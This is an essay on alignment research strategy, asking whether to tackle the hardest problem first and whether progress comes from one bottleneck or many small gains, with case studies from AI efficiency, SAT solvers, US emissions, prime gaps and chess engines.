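The alignment researcher Johannes Mayer argues that people in his field too often avoid the hard parts of their own plans. Suppose a plan requires solving problems A, B and C, and nobody is sure C can be solved. A researcher who works on A because it looks manageable will have wasted her time if C turns out to be impossible. Mayer worries most when A is fun or gives quick feedback, because she will then feel she is constantly making progress. Working for long periods without feedback can also be distressing, which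 makes A even more tempting.

He makes an exception for work on A that will help with C or show whether C can be solved. He also thinks it can make sense to start with a problem whose solution would help with many others. He objects to working on A in order to avoid C.

Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, recommends a similar rule from Astro Teller, the head of X, a laboratory for speculative inventions owned by Google's parent company. The rule is to train a monkey before building the pedestal it will perform on, because the pedestal is useless if the monkey can't learn. Duke says that people who tackle the hard part first find out sooner if a project won't work, when they have spent less and find it easier to quit. X can then put its money into a different invention. An alignment researcher can also give up an approach early, but somebody still has to solve alignment, so finding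 out early helps her most if she has another approach to try.

Several people disagreed with Mayer. One replied that clearing away the easy parts of a hard problem makes it easier to focus on what remains, and that solving easier versions builds the tools and intuition it needs. The commenter also thought that a hard problem can have many formulations, and that people learn to notice the important differences between formulations only by working on similar problems. Mayer thought this advice was compatible with his own. The two are compatible if the researcher eventually moves on to the hard problem, but neither Mayer nor the commenter said how she would know when she was ready.

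Another commenter thought that if C is a mess and nobody knows where to start, researchers should first ask three questions:

1. Is there any reason to think the whole problem can be solved, even in principle?
2. Can they get most of the value without solving the hardest part?
3. Can they cheaply check whether their approaches to A and B will work?

If the answers are yes, no and no, the commenter agreed that they should attack C, but thought that this combination hardly ever occurs.

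The commenter imagined a company whose app helps parents find childcare. The company has to attract enough parents and carers in each area and check the carers' licences and backgrounds. It would also like every phone to show the correct list of free places at all times, even without a connection. Computer scientists have proved that this is impossible. When the connection between two devices breaks, each must either stop answering or risk giving an answer that is out of date. If the company started with this problem, its hardest, it would never finish. But it can do well without solving the problem, because long interruptions are rare and parents can put up with an occasional mistake.

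Mayer replied that a company can partly solve a problem and make a little more money, whereas alignment requires solving every part. He thinks that people who deployed a very capable AI system with 90% of the solution would still die, so he expects the answer to the second question to be no for alignment. He agreed that the first question is a good one to start with, and said that people should change plans if they prove C impossible.

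The commenter doubted that partial success is worthless in alignment, and thought the answer might depend on whether a single self-improving system could take control of everything. The commenter's own candidate for C was the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in another's interests. Anyone who solved it would also remove much of the world's corruption and mismanagement and could make trillions of dollars, and that nobody has suggests it is extremely hard. The commenter expected most attempts to produce nothing. Better methods for seeing what a network has learned, or for detecting when it is operating outside the conditions it was trained for, might make up for the gaps in a partial solution to C or lead to a plan that doesn't need one.

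Mayer objected that this C was more or less the whole of alignment, so listing it beside A and B did not divide the problem. He suggested drawing the problem as a tree, splitting every large task into smaller ones until each is obviously solvable. The hardest part is then whichever task nobody knows how to split. This is a clearer instruction than "work on C", but the researcher can't be sure that her tree has all the necessary branches. Two people who both want to work on the hardest part may therefore disagree about what it is.

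### Must researchers be able to describe the hard part?

Nate Soares and Paul Christiano had that disagreement in 2022. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) asked whether each of more than a dozen research plans would help with the sharp left turn that he predicts. He judged that at least nine either assumed the problem away or hoped to avoid it. He thought that about three lines of research supported by MIRI, his own institute, were attempts on some part of it, as were Wentworth's work on natural abstraction and perhaps the most ambitious efforts to understand the inner workings of networks. He didn't expect natural abstraction to succeed, but wanted many more people to make attempts of that kind.

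One of the plans he criticised came from Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Its researchers wanted to train a *reporter*, an extra piece of network that would answer questions about what an AI system knows, including things people can't check. Soares gave two reasons why the reporter might stop working. First, the system might gain new abilities outside the training process, just as people gained most of their technical knowledge through culture rather than genes. Developers who relied on training might then be unable to correct bad behaviour in time. Second, the system might start to use concepts that the reporter could not interpret. Somebody who had followed the evolution of mammals with a brain scanner might have learned to decode the scans, but would still have been lost when one species began to do abstract mathematics.

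Christiano found this too vague to help him. He thinks researchers should find and work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, even if they suspect that others will appear later. His team writes down an algorithm that is supposed to solve a problem, then looks for a specific case in which it would do the wrong thing, concentrating on cases that known techniques seem least likely to handle. Christiano wanted Soares to describe what the AI system would be computing when the reporter failed. When he tried this himself, he saw difficulties but none that looked fatal to the plan.

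Christiano used "concrete" to mean that people should be able to give examples of a difficulty, explain why it defeats particular approaches, and change their minds if the explanation is wrong. The difficulty didn't have to be mathematically formal. He compared his team to a cryptographer who sees that an attacker could secretly intercept messages between two people and sets out to prevent it. A sceptic tells the cryptographer that this misses the real problem, which is that security is hard. He thinks that even the most careful security experts spend most of their time on specific risks.

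Wentworth objected that Christiano seemed to assume that describing the problem concretely was not itself the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already describe may reach the hard part far too slowly, or never. He recommended looking at failures that seem similar across many strategies, then trying to state precisely what they have in common. He thought people could mostly ignore strategies that don't address a suspected bottleneck, even before anyone has defined it precisely. He compared waiting for a precise definition to refusing to believe that an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

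Christiano agreed that a pattern found in many failures would be good evidence of a deeper problem, but he didn't think the sharp left turn was such a pattern. The plans he had examined failed for more basic reasons that people could describe, so nobody had a set of plans that avoided those difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn. He was willing to be persuaded by an argument without examples, but had not yet found one convincing.

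Someone else worried that researchers who followed Wentworth could spend years trying to define a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth answered that they have two chances to discover this. They may never notice a pattern, or they may find that it no longer holds when they try to state it precisely. He also argued that his method is better than Christiano's because it uses strictly more evidence, including hunches that nobody can yet explain. But extra evidence helps only if people give it the right weight, and Wentworth himself calls human pattern-matching notoriously unreliable.

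Steinhardt's experience gives each of them some support. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason. He had enough information to see this after about two weeks, so he could have saved most of that time by stopping to look for a pattern. However, he got that information by trying specific approaches.

Soares accepts that his view is hard to test, and calls this inconvenient. He doesn't expect much more evidence about the sharp left turn before it happens, so people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. If a system answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, for example, he doesn't count that as much evidence that alignment is easy. He named a few things that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence. If Soares is right,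 Xu's approach has a serious problem, because it depends on attempts having informative results, and many attempts will appear to succeed whether or not the bottleneck is there.

This makes the dispute partly about forecasts. One researcher whose position Soares had sketched gave Soares's view about a 20% chance of being right. Another thought a sharp left turn unlikely and preferred to work on the futures he did expect. Under Xu's rule that people should work on whichever risk they can reduce fastest, a 20% chance could justify a lot of effort, but only from people who know some way to reduce the risk.

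Soares offered one fairly concrete test problem, building an AI system that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is much easier to define than human values, yet he said that nobody has any idea how to keep a system aimed even at that once its abilities grow quickly. One commenter tried to design a suitable training scheme and realised partway through that the most important abilities might come from a process inside the system that the training didn't control. They had read about this concern, but had not understood until then why more training might not fix it. This is a single anecdote, but the concrete attempt helped the commenter see a problem that general arguments had not made clear.

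### The missing record

There seems to be no systematic record of which bottlenecks researchers named in advance and whether they turned out to be right. The familiar cases, such as the ship's compass and Edison's direct current, come from histories of technology and involve engineers who could see the fault in a working system. Historians also have less reason to write about a field that spent ten years on an agreed bottleneck and then found that the obstacle was somewhere else.

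The evidence is better on a related question, whether laboratories gain from trying things when they don't know what will work. *Exploit or Explore?* examines the same laboratories that became more productive by exploring unfamiliar projects, which worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. They had more than 300,000 possible projects, one for each molecule, and an attempt could fail at any of several stages. In simulations without exploration, the laboratories produced substantially fewer structures and earned fewer citations. This supports Xu's view that people learn where to work partly by working. But the laboratories could tell whether they had found a structure, and they were choosing among many similar projects, not looking for one obstacle that held up all the others.

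Predictions recorded before anyone knows the outcome could help settle the argument between Xu and Wentworth. Each researcher would name a bottleneck, say what would count as solving it and what should then become possible, and estimate how likely they are to be right. If researchers who were 90% sure were right about nine times in ten, that would be evidence for Wentworth's view that researchers can know when they know enough. If they were right only half the time, Xu's doubts would look well founded. The record would take years to build, and its first results would come from fields where outcomes are quick and clear, so it might be a poor guide to alignment.

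Soares's 2022 survey is a partial example, since he said which plans address the hard part and which don't. People won't be able to check most of those judgements until much more capable systems exist, but they can already start to check one about politics. Soares dismissed the hope that AI companies would agree not to race one another, saying that the chance had passed in about 2015. A reader later commented that more recent developments should count heavily in favour of that plan, although the reader still thought it would probably fail.

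## Do gains come from a few large advances or from many small ones?

Looking for a bottleneck makes sense only if hard problems usually have one. In his 2018 essay on small gains, Wentworth gave a general reason to expect this, the 80/20 rule of thumb, which says that about 20% of the causes of something produce about 80% of the effect. If it holds, people who work on the other causes are mostly wasting their time.

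The 80/20 rule supports the idea of a single bottleneck less than it first seems to. If a problem has five causes, one may produce 80% of the effect, but if it has a hundred, that 80% may come from twenty separate causes. A field that depends on twenty things somewhat resembles those Greenblatt describes.

Wentworth also named human height as an exception. Many genes each affect it slightly, so anyone designing a genome for a very tall person would have to make many small changes. Suppose 100 genes each have a tall version that adds one centimetre, and everyone has an even chance of inheriting each tall version. Nearly everybody would have between 35 and 65 of them, but somebody with all 100 would be half a metre taller than average.

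Wentworth suggests a way to recognise such cases. When many small causes add up, the results usually follow a bell curve, as people's heights do. This test is hard to apply to research because each field has only one history, so there is no distribution to plot. Wentworth believes that most problems are more like his slow program. People on both sides named cases that can help check this, including AI capabilities and SAT solving from Greenblatt and American carbon emissions from Wentworth.

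### The transformer and the smaller improvements

Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs a quarter of the computing is a fourfold gain. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where that gain came from.

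The researchers took a very small language model, with about 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much computing the model needed to predict unseen text equally well. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network. A newer optimiser gave 67%, and a better way of representing word order gave 44%. Other changes gave less than 20%.

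These are the kind of small improvements Greenblatt has in mind, but they did not multiply as his account suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them together, the model lost a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55. They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T Ford into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing one part at a time would overestimate how much each new part had contributed.

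The researchers then compared whole designs at different sizes. Before 2017 many language models were *LSTMs*, networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. The *transformer*, which replaced them, can relate each word directly to the words before it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gains from the smaller improvements made since 2017 hardly changed with scale.

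A second change, in how developers divide computing between a larger model and more training text, also mattered more at larger scales. Under advice that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 100 times as much computing would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. The mistake made little difference in the range that Kaplan's team had tested, and more beyond it.

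Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360 times, divided as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total gain | Total gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% | about 10× |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% | about 910× |
| All the smaller improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% | about 1,290× |

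The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each counts as half of it. By this measure the small improvements contributed only 12%, but without them the total gain would fall from 3,360-fold to about 1,290-fold, a loss of more than 60%. The transformer ranks first by either method, but how important the small improvements look depends on which method is used.

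The answer also depends on how much computing power a developer has. For models trained with about 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20 times. If the small improvements were worth the same 2.6 times at this scale, they would make up about a third of that gain. The finding that one or two advances dominate therefore applies mainly to developers with a lot of computing power.

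The total is also an extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million adjustable values, and the 2023 computing budget was more than ten thousand times that of the experiments. If the transformer's advantage grew 25% faster or slower with scale than measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with performance at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held fixed. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so their ranking is more reliable than the total.

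Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale probably explain much of the measured progress, but warns against relying on a single paper that extrapolates so far. The article discusses an earlier version of the paper, which put the total above 20,000 at a somewhat larger budget. Other estimates are little help in checking the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

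*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the gains have been larger at large scales but suggests another possible reason. Developers were increasing their computing power every year, so they may have looked for methods that would benefit from the increase. If computing power had stayed scarce, they might have found different methods, and the gains might have been spread more evenly.

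### Whether better data is one advance or many

The total of 3,360 leaves out improvements in training text. The writer Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these were the main source of progress, and a later experiment gives this some support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. Over the whole period, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

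Better text helped even models built from old recipes, and better recipes helped even when the text was old. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in test scores, which fits Greenblatt's claim that components seldom interact in complicated ways. But as in Gundlach's experiments, the combined gain was much smaller than the separate results would suggest. It was about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times gives 44.

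These models were also small, and Patel and Han think careful filtering of text may matter less for large ones. They add that newer recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small-scale measure of efficiency can't show.

Data looks like a dominant cause only because Patel and Han counted all the improvements to it as one large advance. These included gathering pages from the whole internet instead of those linked on Reddit, extracting the text better, and training programs to predict which pages would help. If each step is counted separately, they are many small advances. Greenblatt remarked that it looks like automated researchers could make many such improvements just by training models on different text and comparing the results.

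Measures of efficiency miss some small contributions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, problems with communication between them cut the figure to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. Their work has made training 1.5 times as fast, but an outsider sees only that the company has more chips and still uses 60% of their capacity. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total. He separately lists important changes that are hard to express as efficiency gains, such as training models on human feedback and letting them reason at length before answering.

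For the best models, computing may have mattered more than any of these methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold during the period it covers, and that better methods contributed modestly by comparison at the frontier. Even if so, the transformer would be part of the reason developers could use that computing so well.

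Wentworth told Greenblatt that people had already solved the central problem of deep learning and that only small advances remained. If the transformer was the solution, Gundlach's figures support him. But deep learning had been succeeding for about five years before the transformer appeared, so someone who made the same claim in 2014 would have missed the largest advance still to come.

### Old solvers on new computers

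Researchers have compared SAT solvers in regular competitions for decades. Suppose a logical formula encodes the rules for a dinner party, such as "invite Ann or Ben" and "don't invite Ben with Carla". Older solvers build a guest list one choice at a time until it breaks a rule, then go back and change an earlier choice. Solvers with *conflict-driven clause learning* also record why the list failed. If the failure shows that Ann and David can never both come, the solver adds that as a rule and avoids every other list that includes them both.

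Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested how much of the progress came from better solvers and how much from faster computers. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas the solvers in each group solved on average.

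| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better solvers had been at least as important as better hardware. But the number of formulas that at least one solver in the group could solve was the same for both groups, at 124.

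The share of the improvement from 53 to 191 that is due to hardware depends on which change is counted first. If the new computer comes first, it adds 27 formulas (20% of the improvement), and the new solvers then add 111. If the new solvers come first, they add 41, and the new computer then adds 97 (70%). Together, the two changes add more than the sum of what each adds alone, perhaps partly because developers tune solvers for the machines they have.

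Clause learning raises a similar difficulty. Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that represent different periods, along with several other well-known solvers.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's look-ahead solver, without clause learning | 15 | 20 |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 |
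| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

All the solvers below the first row learn from conflicts. On the old computer, the early ones raised the best result from 15 to 73, and later refinements raised it to 106. The early solvers therefore account for about 64% of the gain, as Wentworth would expect. On the new computer, they raised the best result from 20 to 93, and later refinements raised it to 195, so their share is only about 42%. It falls to about a third if the comparison starts from another of Knuth's older solvers, which simplifies formulas before it searches and solved 45 on the new computer.

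The later refinements include better ways to simplify formulas, discard learned rules that are no longer useful, restart the search and choose what to try next. They look much more like Greenblatt's picture. On the 2019 computer, most of their benefit had arrived by 2008, but on the 1999 computer only about a third had. The 2019 computer's results may understate progress after 2008. A solver that already solves 178 of 200 formulas has little room to improve, and the formulas came from competitions held up to 2012, so they don't measure progress on the harder formulas people wanted to solve later.

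Even the early advance combined several ideas. The solvers that became dominant around 2001 used clause learning along with faster ways to store formulas and better methods for choosing the next step. The programs differ in too many ways for these results to show what clause learning would have achieved alone.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 review by Grace that covered SAT solving, chess, Go and two other areas of computing. Grace found that improvements tended to be small and formed a fairly smooth curve over time, though the data were noisy and people had probably chosen areas where progress was fast. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out a dominant advance. The transformer's benefits would also look gradual, because developers gained more from it each year as their computing power grew.

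### American power stations

In 2018, Wentworth gave the example of falling carbon emissions from electricity generation in the United States. New drilling methods had made natural gas cheap, and power companies were replacing coal with it. Gas releases about half as much carbon as coal for the same energy. Wentworth wrote that this switch accounted for practically all the reduction of the previous ten years, and that decades of academic work on solar panels had so far made barely any difference. He predicted that one measure would end up far more effective than all the others combined.

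A commenter answered with figures for 2005–2017 from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. EIA's *Carbon dioxide emissions from the U.S. power sector have declined 28%* (2018) gives the same total for demand and a single total for changes in fuel, which the commenter's figures divide into two parts.

| Contribution to lower emissions in 2017 | Million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> | Share of all three | Share without demand |
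|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in electricity demand | 654 | 50% | – |
| Switching between fossil fuels | 329 | 25% | 51% |
| More power from carbon-free sources | 316 | 24% | 49% |

The commenter thought these figures demolished Wentworth's argument. Wentworth replied that slower demand had contributed more than the other two combined, though that figure compares actual emissions with what they would have been if demand had kept growing. He also said that the switch to gas was larger than all the other actual reductions combined. But the margins in these two comparisons were only 9 million and 13 million tonnes, and he agreed that the switch had not produced practically all of the reduction. He withdrew his claim that people's work on wind power had been basically useless.

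He did not withdraw his claim about solar, which he estimated from the agency's data at about 10% of the reduction. He put gas and wind together at about 80%, and said that two causes were still very different from many small ones. This claim is much weaker than the one in his essay, and it gives people working on wind power no reason to switch to gas.

Whether demand should count depends on the question. The agency's figure assumes that demand would otherwise have grown by 1.9% a year, as it did from 1996 to 2005, but it fell slightly. Compared with flat demand, its contribution would be close to zero. The period also matters. In a similar calculation for 2013, EIA put the effect of slower demand at roughly 400 million tonnes. Demand, like data in AI, also combines several causes, including more efficient appliances, changes in industry and people's habits.

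A later official account supports Wentworth somewhat more. EIA's *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts from coal* (2021) reports that emissions in 2019 were 32% below their 2005 level, and attributes this largely to the shift from coal to gas. Its 2005 total is higher than the 2018 account implies, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 2018 account groups solar with wind and nuclear power, so it can't confirm Wentworth's 10%. It reports only that carbon-free sources rose from 28% to 38% of the electricity supply between 2005 and 2017, with nearly all the growth in renewables.

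Wentworth said he had meant his prediction to apply further into the future and still expected it to come true. A breakdown that ends in 2019 can't settle whether it will. Another commenter pointed out that switching to gas can cut emissions only up to a limit. If gas emits half as much as coal, replacing every coal plant with gas can only halve their emissions. Further cuts require sources such as wind and solar, even if those have contributed less so far. The largest contributor in one period may therefore add little in the next, just as programmers gain little from speeding up a step they have already made fast.

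Past shares also don't show where more effort would have helped. Wentworth asked whether emissions would have been lower if the money and campaigning behind solar and wind had gone to gas instead. According to the 2018 account, market prices drove most of the switch to gas, while state policies and tax incentives drove most of the growth in renewables. If power companies would have switched to gas anyway, a campaign for gas might have achieved little, and people could have done more good by working on renewables, even though renewables contributed less.

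### Where earlier work has already taken the large gains

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that the 80/20 rule works best where nobody has yet tried very hard, because people usually take the large gains first and leave mostly small ones. Evolution has been selecting living things for a very long time, which could explain why traits such as height now depend on many small genetic differences.

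SAT solving fits this idea fairly well, since a long series of refinements followed the early solvers that learned from conflicts. So do the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in transformers after 2017. But the mistake in balancing model size and training text went uncorrected until 2022, even though many people were trying to make training more efficient. It made little difference at the scale where researchers first looked, but it wasted much more computation as they trained larger models. A field can therefore run out of large gains and then find new ones when its circumstances change.

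Another commenter replied that a system may be highly optimised for one goal and still offer large gains for another. The first commenter had made a similar point about OpenAI, arguing that the company had obvious large gains available in safety because it had concentrated on capabilities. If so, large advances may remain to be made in alignment, even if capabilities now progress mostly through small ones. This would support Wentworth's advice to look for a bottleneck, but also Greenblatt's confidence in current methods, since people who have not tried very hard to make those methods safe may still have a lot to gain from them.

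## How much earlier work survives when the central problem is solved?

Wentworth expects the solution to a field's central problem to make most earlier specialised work worthless. People can check this in fields that have changed their methods and recorded what they stopped using. Detailed records exist for computer chess and for one problem about prime numbers. Alignment's record is shorter and harder to interpret, because nobody has solved its central problem, if it has one. All three cases are well known, not randomly sampled, so they can show how work survives a change of method but not how often it does.

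### Gaps between prime numbers

Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do, but nobody has proved it. Until 2013 nobody had even proved that some fixed gap, however large, occurs infinitely often. Yitang Zhang then showed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million.

Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers that can contain several primes. The pattern 0, 2, 6 stands for the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6, which are 5, 7 and 11 when n is 5, and 11, 13 and 17 when n is 11. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is useless because one of its three numbers is always divisible by 3. Zhang proved that if a usable pattern has 3.5 million numbers, at least two of them are prime for infinitely many values of n. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern, and he found a pattern less than 70 million wide. Mathematicians can lower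 the 70 million bound by proving the same result for patterns with fewer numbers, or by finding a narrower pattern with 3.5 million numbers.

To show that two members are prime, Zhang used a method developed by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım. It gives each n a score, which is higher when the numbers in the pattern look more likely to be prime. It then averages the number of primes in the pattern, giving more weight to values of n with higher scores. If the average is above one, some n must give at least two primes.

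The calculation depends on how evenly primes are spread among remainders. For example, dividing any prime other than 2 and 5 by 10 leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a quarter of primes leave each one. The proof needs similar facts about most divisors up to some limit, and if the limit is higher, a smaller pattern is enough. An older result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, supplies these facts up to about the square root of the numbers being searched. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown that a much stronger, unproved conjecture about remainders would give a bound of 16, so the lack of stronger results about remainders looked like the bottleneck. Zhang proved such a result slightly beyond the square root, though only for divisors with no large prime factors.

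Other mathematicians began to improve his bound within days. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects their recollections. Polymath is the shared pseudonym of mathematicians who work on a problem together in public, mostly in blog comments. One person had already lowered the bound to about 63 million by replacing one crude estimate. The group then divided into five teams, which the mathematician Terence Tao compares to a factory production line. Two teams improved different kinds of estimate about remainders, a third combined the estimates, a fourth worked out how large the pattern had to be, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. The bound fell almost daily for several weeks.

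After three months the bound was 4,680, from a pattern with 632 members. Polymath (2014) reported that the limit on divisors had risen from the power 1/2 + 1/584 of the numbers under study to the power 1/2 + 7/300, which made the exponent's excess over 1/2 nearly 14 times as large. This was the kind of research Greenblatt describes. Together the teams' gains made the bound about 15,000 times smaller.

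The group was still proofreading its paper in October 2013 when James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he soon reduced to 600. He had stayed out of the project to avoid competing with it, and had returned to an idea he had had several months earlier. The existing method scored n by the factors of the product of all the numbers in the pattern. Maynard instead used the factors of each number separately, which picked out primes so much better that a pattern with 105 members was enough. Tao found the same approach independently. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls the new proof much simpler. Maynard and the Polymath group then worked together to lower the bound to 246, using a pattern with 50 members.

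The 246 bound needs no information about remainders beyond the old theorem, so it does without the estimates that Tao describes as the most difficult and novel part of both Zhang's work and the first Polymath project. Pintz (2014), in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, adds that Maynard's method gives some finite bound even with much weaker knowledge of remainders than the old theorem provides. The obstacle Zhang overcame was therefore a bottleneck only for one way of scoring.

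The teams' careful tuning of the earlier scores was also unnecessary. But the overall strategy survived, as did the search for narrow patterns. The number 246 is the width of the narrowest usable pattern with 50 members. Thomas Engelsma had compiled extensive tables of such patterns more than a decade earlier, and the bound from any proof that ends with a pattern of a certain size depends on how narrow that pattern can be. In Wentworth's terms this was a general result, like the mountain passes in his parable, and someone could have recognised it as one before Maynard's discovery.

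The estimates about remainders also improved results on groups of three or more primes. Maynard's method, unlike Zhang's, can show that such groups keep occurring close together. A measure of how well the scores pick out primes has to exceed 4 for two primes, 8 for three, 12 for four and so on. It rises very slowly as the pattern grows, so larger groups require enormous patterns. According to *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), Polymath's best values were 3.986 for patterns with 53 members and 4.002 for 54, and reducing the number to 50 required a further trick. Without the new estimates, the bound on the distance spanned by m + 1 primes grows roughly like e<sup>4m</sup>, and with Polymath's estimates it grows like e<sup>3.82m</sup>. If these formulas held exactly for small groups, the estimates would reduce the bound by about 30% for three primes and 59% for six.

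The new estimates apply only to divisors without large prime factors. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, explains that in Polymath's approach this restriction outweighed the benefit of the estimates for pairs of primes but not for larger groups. The estimates therefore stayed in use for larger groups after 2014, although the record for pairs no longer relied on them.

In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann brought them back for pairs. She first proved versions with looser restrictions on the divisors, then used the old theorem wherever it applied and the newer estimates beyond its range. This lowered the bound to 240, the smallest possible improvement, because it corresponds to removing one member from the pattern. She believes the method could go further with more computing power. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that she had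 worked on it for about two years, and that the company Axiom Math used her ideas to reach 212 within three days. Axiom Math's preliminary draft (2026) also relies on variants of Polymath's estimates. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* claims a bound of 186 by combining Polymath's estimates with Stadlmann's, and credits the proof to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Sharifi (2026), in *Prime gaps at most 182*, presents manuscripts by the same model that claim a slightly lower bound. These recent results are preprints, so mathematicians may yet find mistakes in them.

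| Result | Bound on the gap | Members in the pattern | Needs estimates beyond the square root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2013 | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Yes |
| First Polymath project, 2013 | 4,680 | 632 | Yes |
| Maynard, 2013 | 600 | 105 | No |
| Polymath with Maynard, 2014 | 246 | 50 | No |
| Stadlmann, 2026 | 240 | 49 | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 186 | 40 | Yes |

For three primes, the best bound briefly did not depend on the newer estimates. *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (Stadlmann, 2023) raised the limit on divisors slightly, to the power 1/2 + 1/40, which lowered the bound from Polymath's 398,130 to 396,504, an improvement of 0.4%. In October 2026 Lewulis reached 31,140 using only the old theorem and a better choice of scores. This one improvement to another part of the proof lowered the bound far more than years of work on remainders had.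 But Lewulis also cites a newer preprint that claims a bound of 20,370 by combining a better calculation with the methods from OpenAI's paper.

In 2014, the first Polymath project seemed to support Wentworth's view about pairs of primes, because its most difficult results contributed nothing to the record. Those results are now used in almost every leading bound. The delay matters for alignment, because researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years can't take much comfort from work that took nearly thirteen years to become useful again.

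The first Polymath project also shows that dividing work into separable parts doesn't protect it from a change of method. The five teams' results fitted together well, but Maynard bypassed most of them by finding a route that needed only one or two of the parts. Greenblatt's claim that small improvements combine easily is therefore compatible with Wentworth's claim that they may not carry over.

It is less clear whether anyone had solved the central problem. If the problem was to prove that some bound exists, Zhang solved it before the Polymath project began. In that case, the project made its gains within his paradigm, and they lost much of their value when Maynard introduced another, as Wentworth would predict. If the problem is to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, it is still open. Methods of this kind can't lower the bound below 6 on their own because of a limitation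 called the parity obstruction, so even the work behind the latest records may turn out to be worthless by Wentworth's measure.

### The evaluation that Stockfish threw away

A chess program has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation scores each position the search reaches to show who is winning. Volunteers improved the free program Stockfish through thousands of small changes to both parts. They decided whether to keep each change using fishtest, a system that plays many games between the new version and the old one.

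For years the evaluation was a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts such as king safety. In 2020 the developers replaced it with a small neural network, using a design called NNUE that programmers had first developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained more than 80 Elo points in a test of 60,000 games. Elo is a rating scale on which an 80-point advantage means an expected score of about 61%, counting a draw as half a win. The gap later grew. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, describes the old formula as about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% for the newer program.

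The developers kept the formula in the program for five more releases without changing it. They hoped its ideas would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but this never happened. By 2023 the program used the formula only in positions where one side was so far ahead in pieces that speed mattered more than accuracy. In a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers explain that they deleted the formula because it made up about a quarter of the code and had become unimportant to the program's strength, though they thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind. A post on a hobbyist's blog, *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), gives the loss in its headline as 2.35 Elo points, which means an expected score of 49.7% against the previous version.

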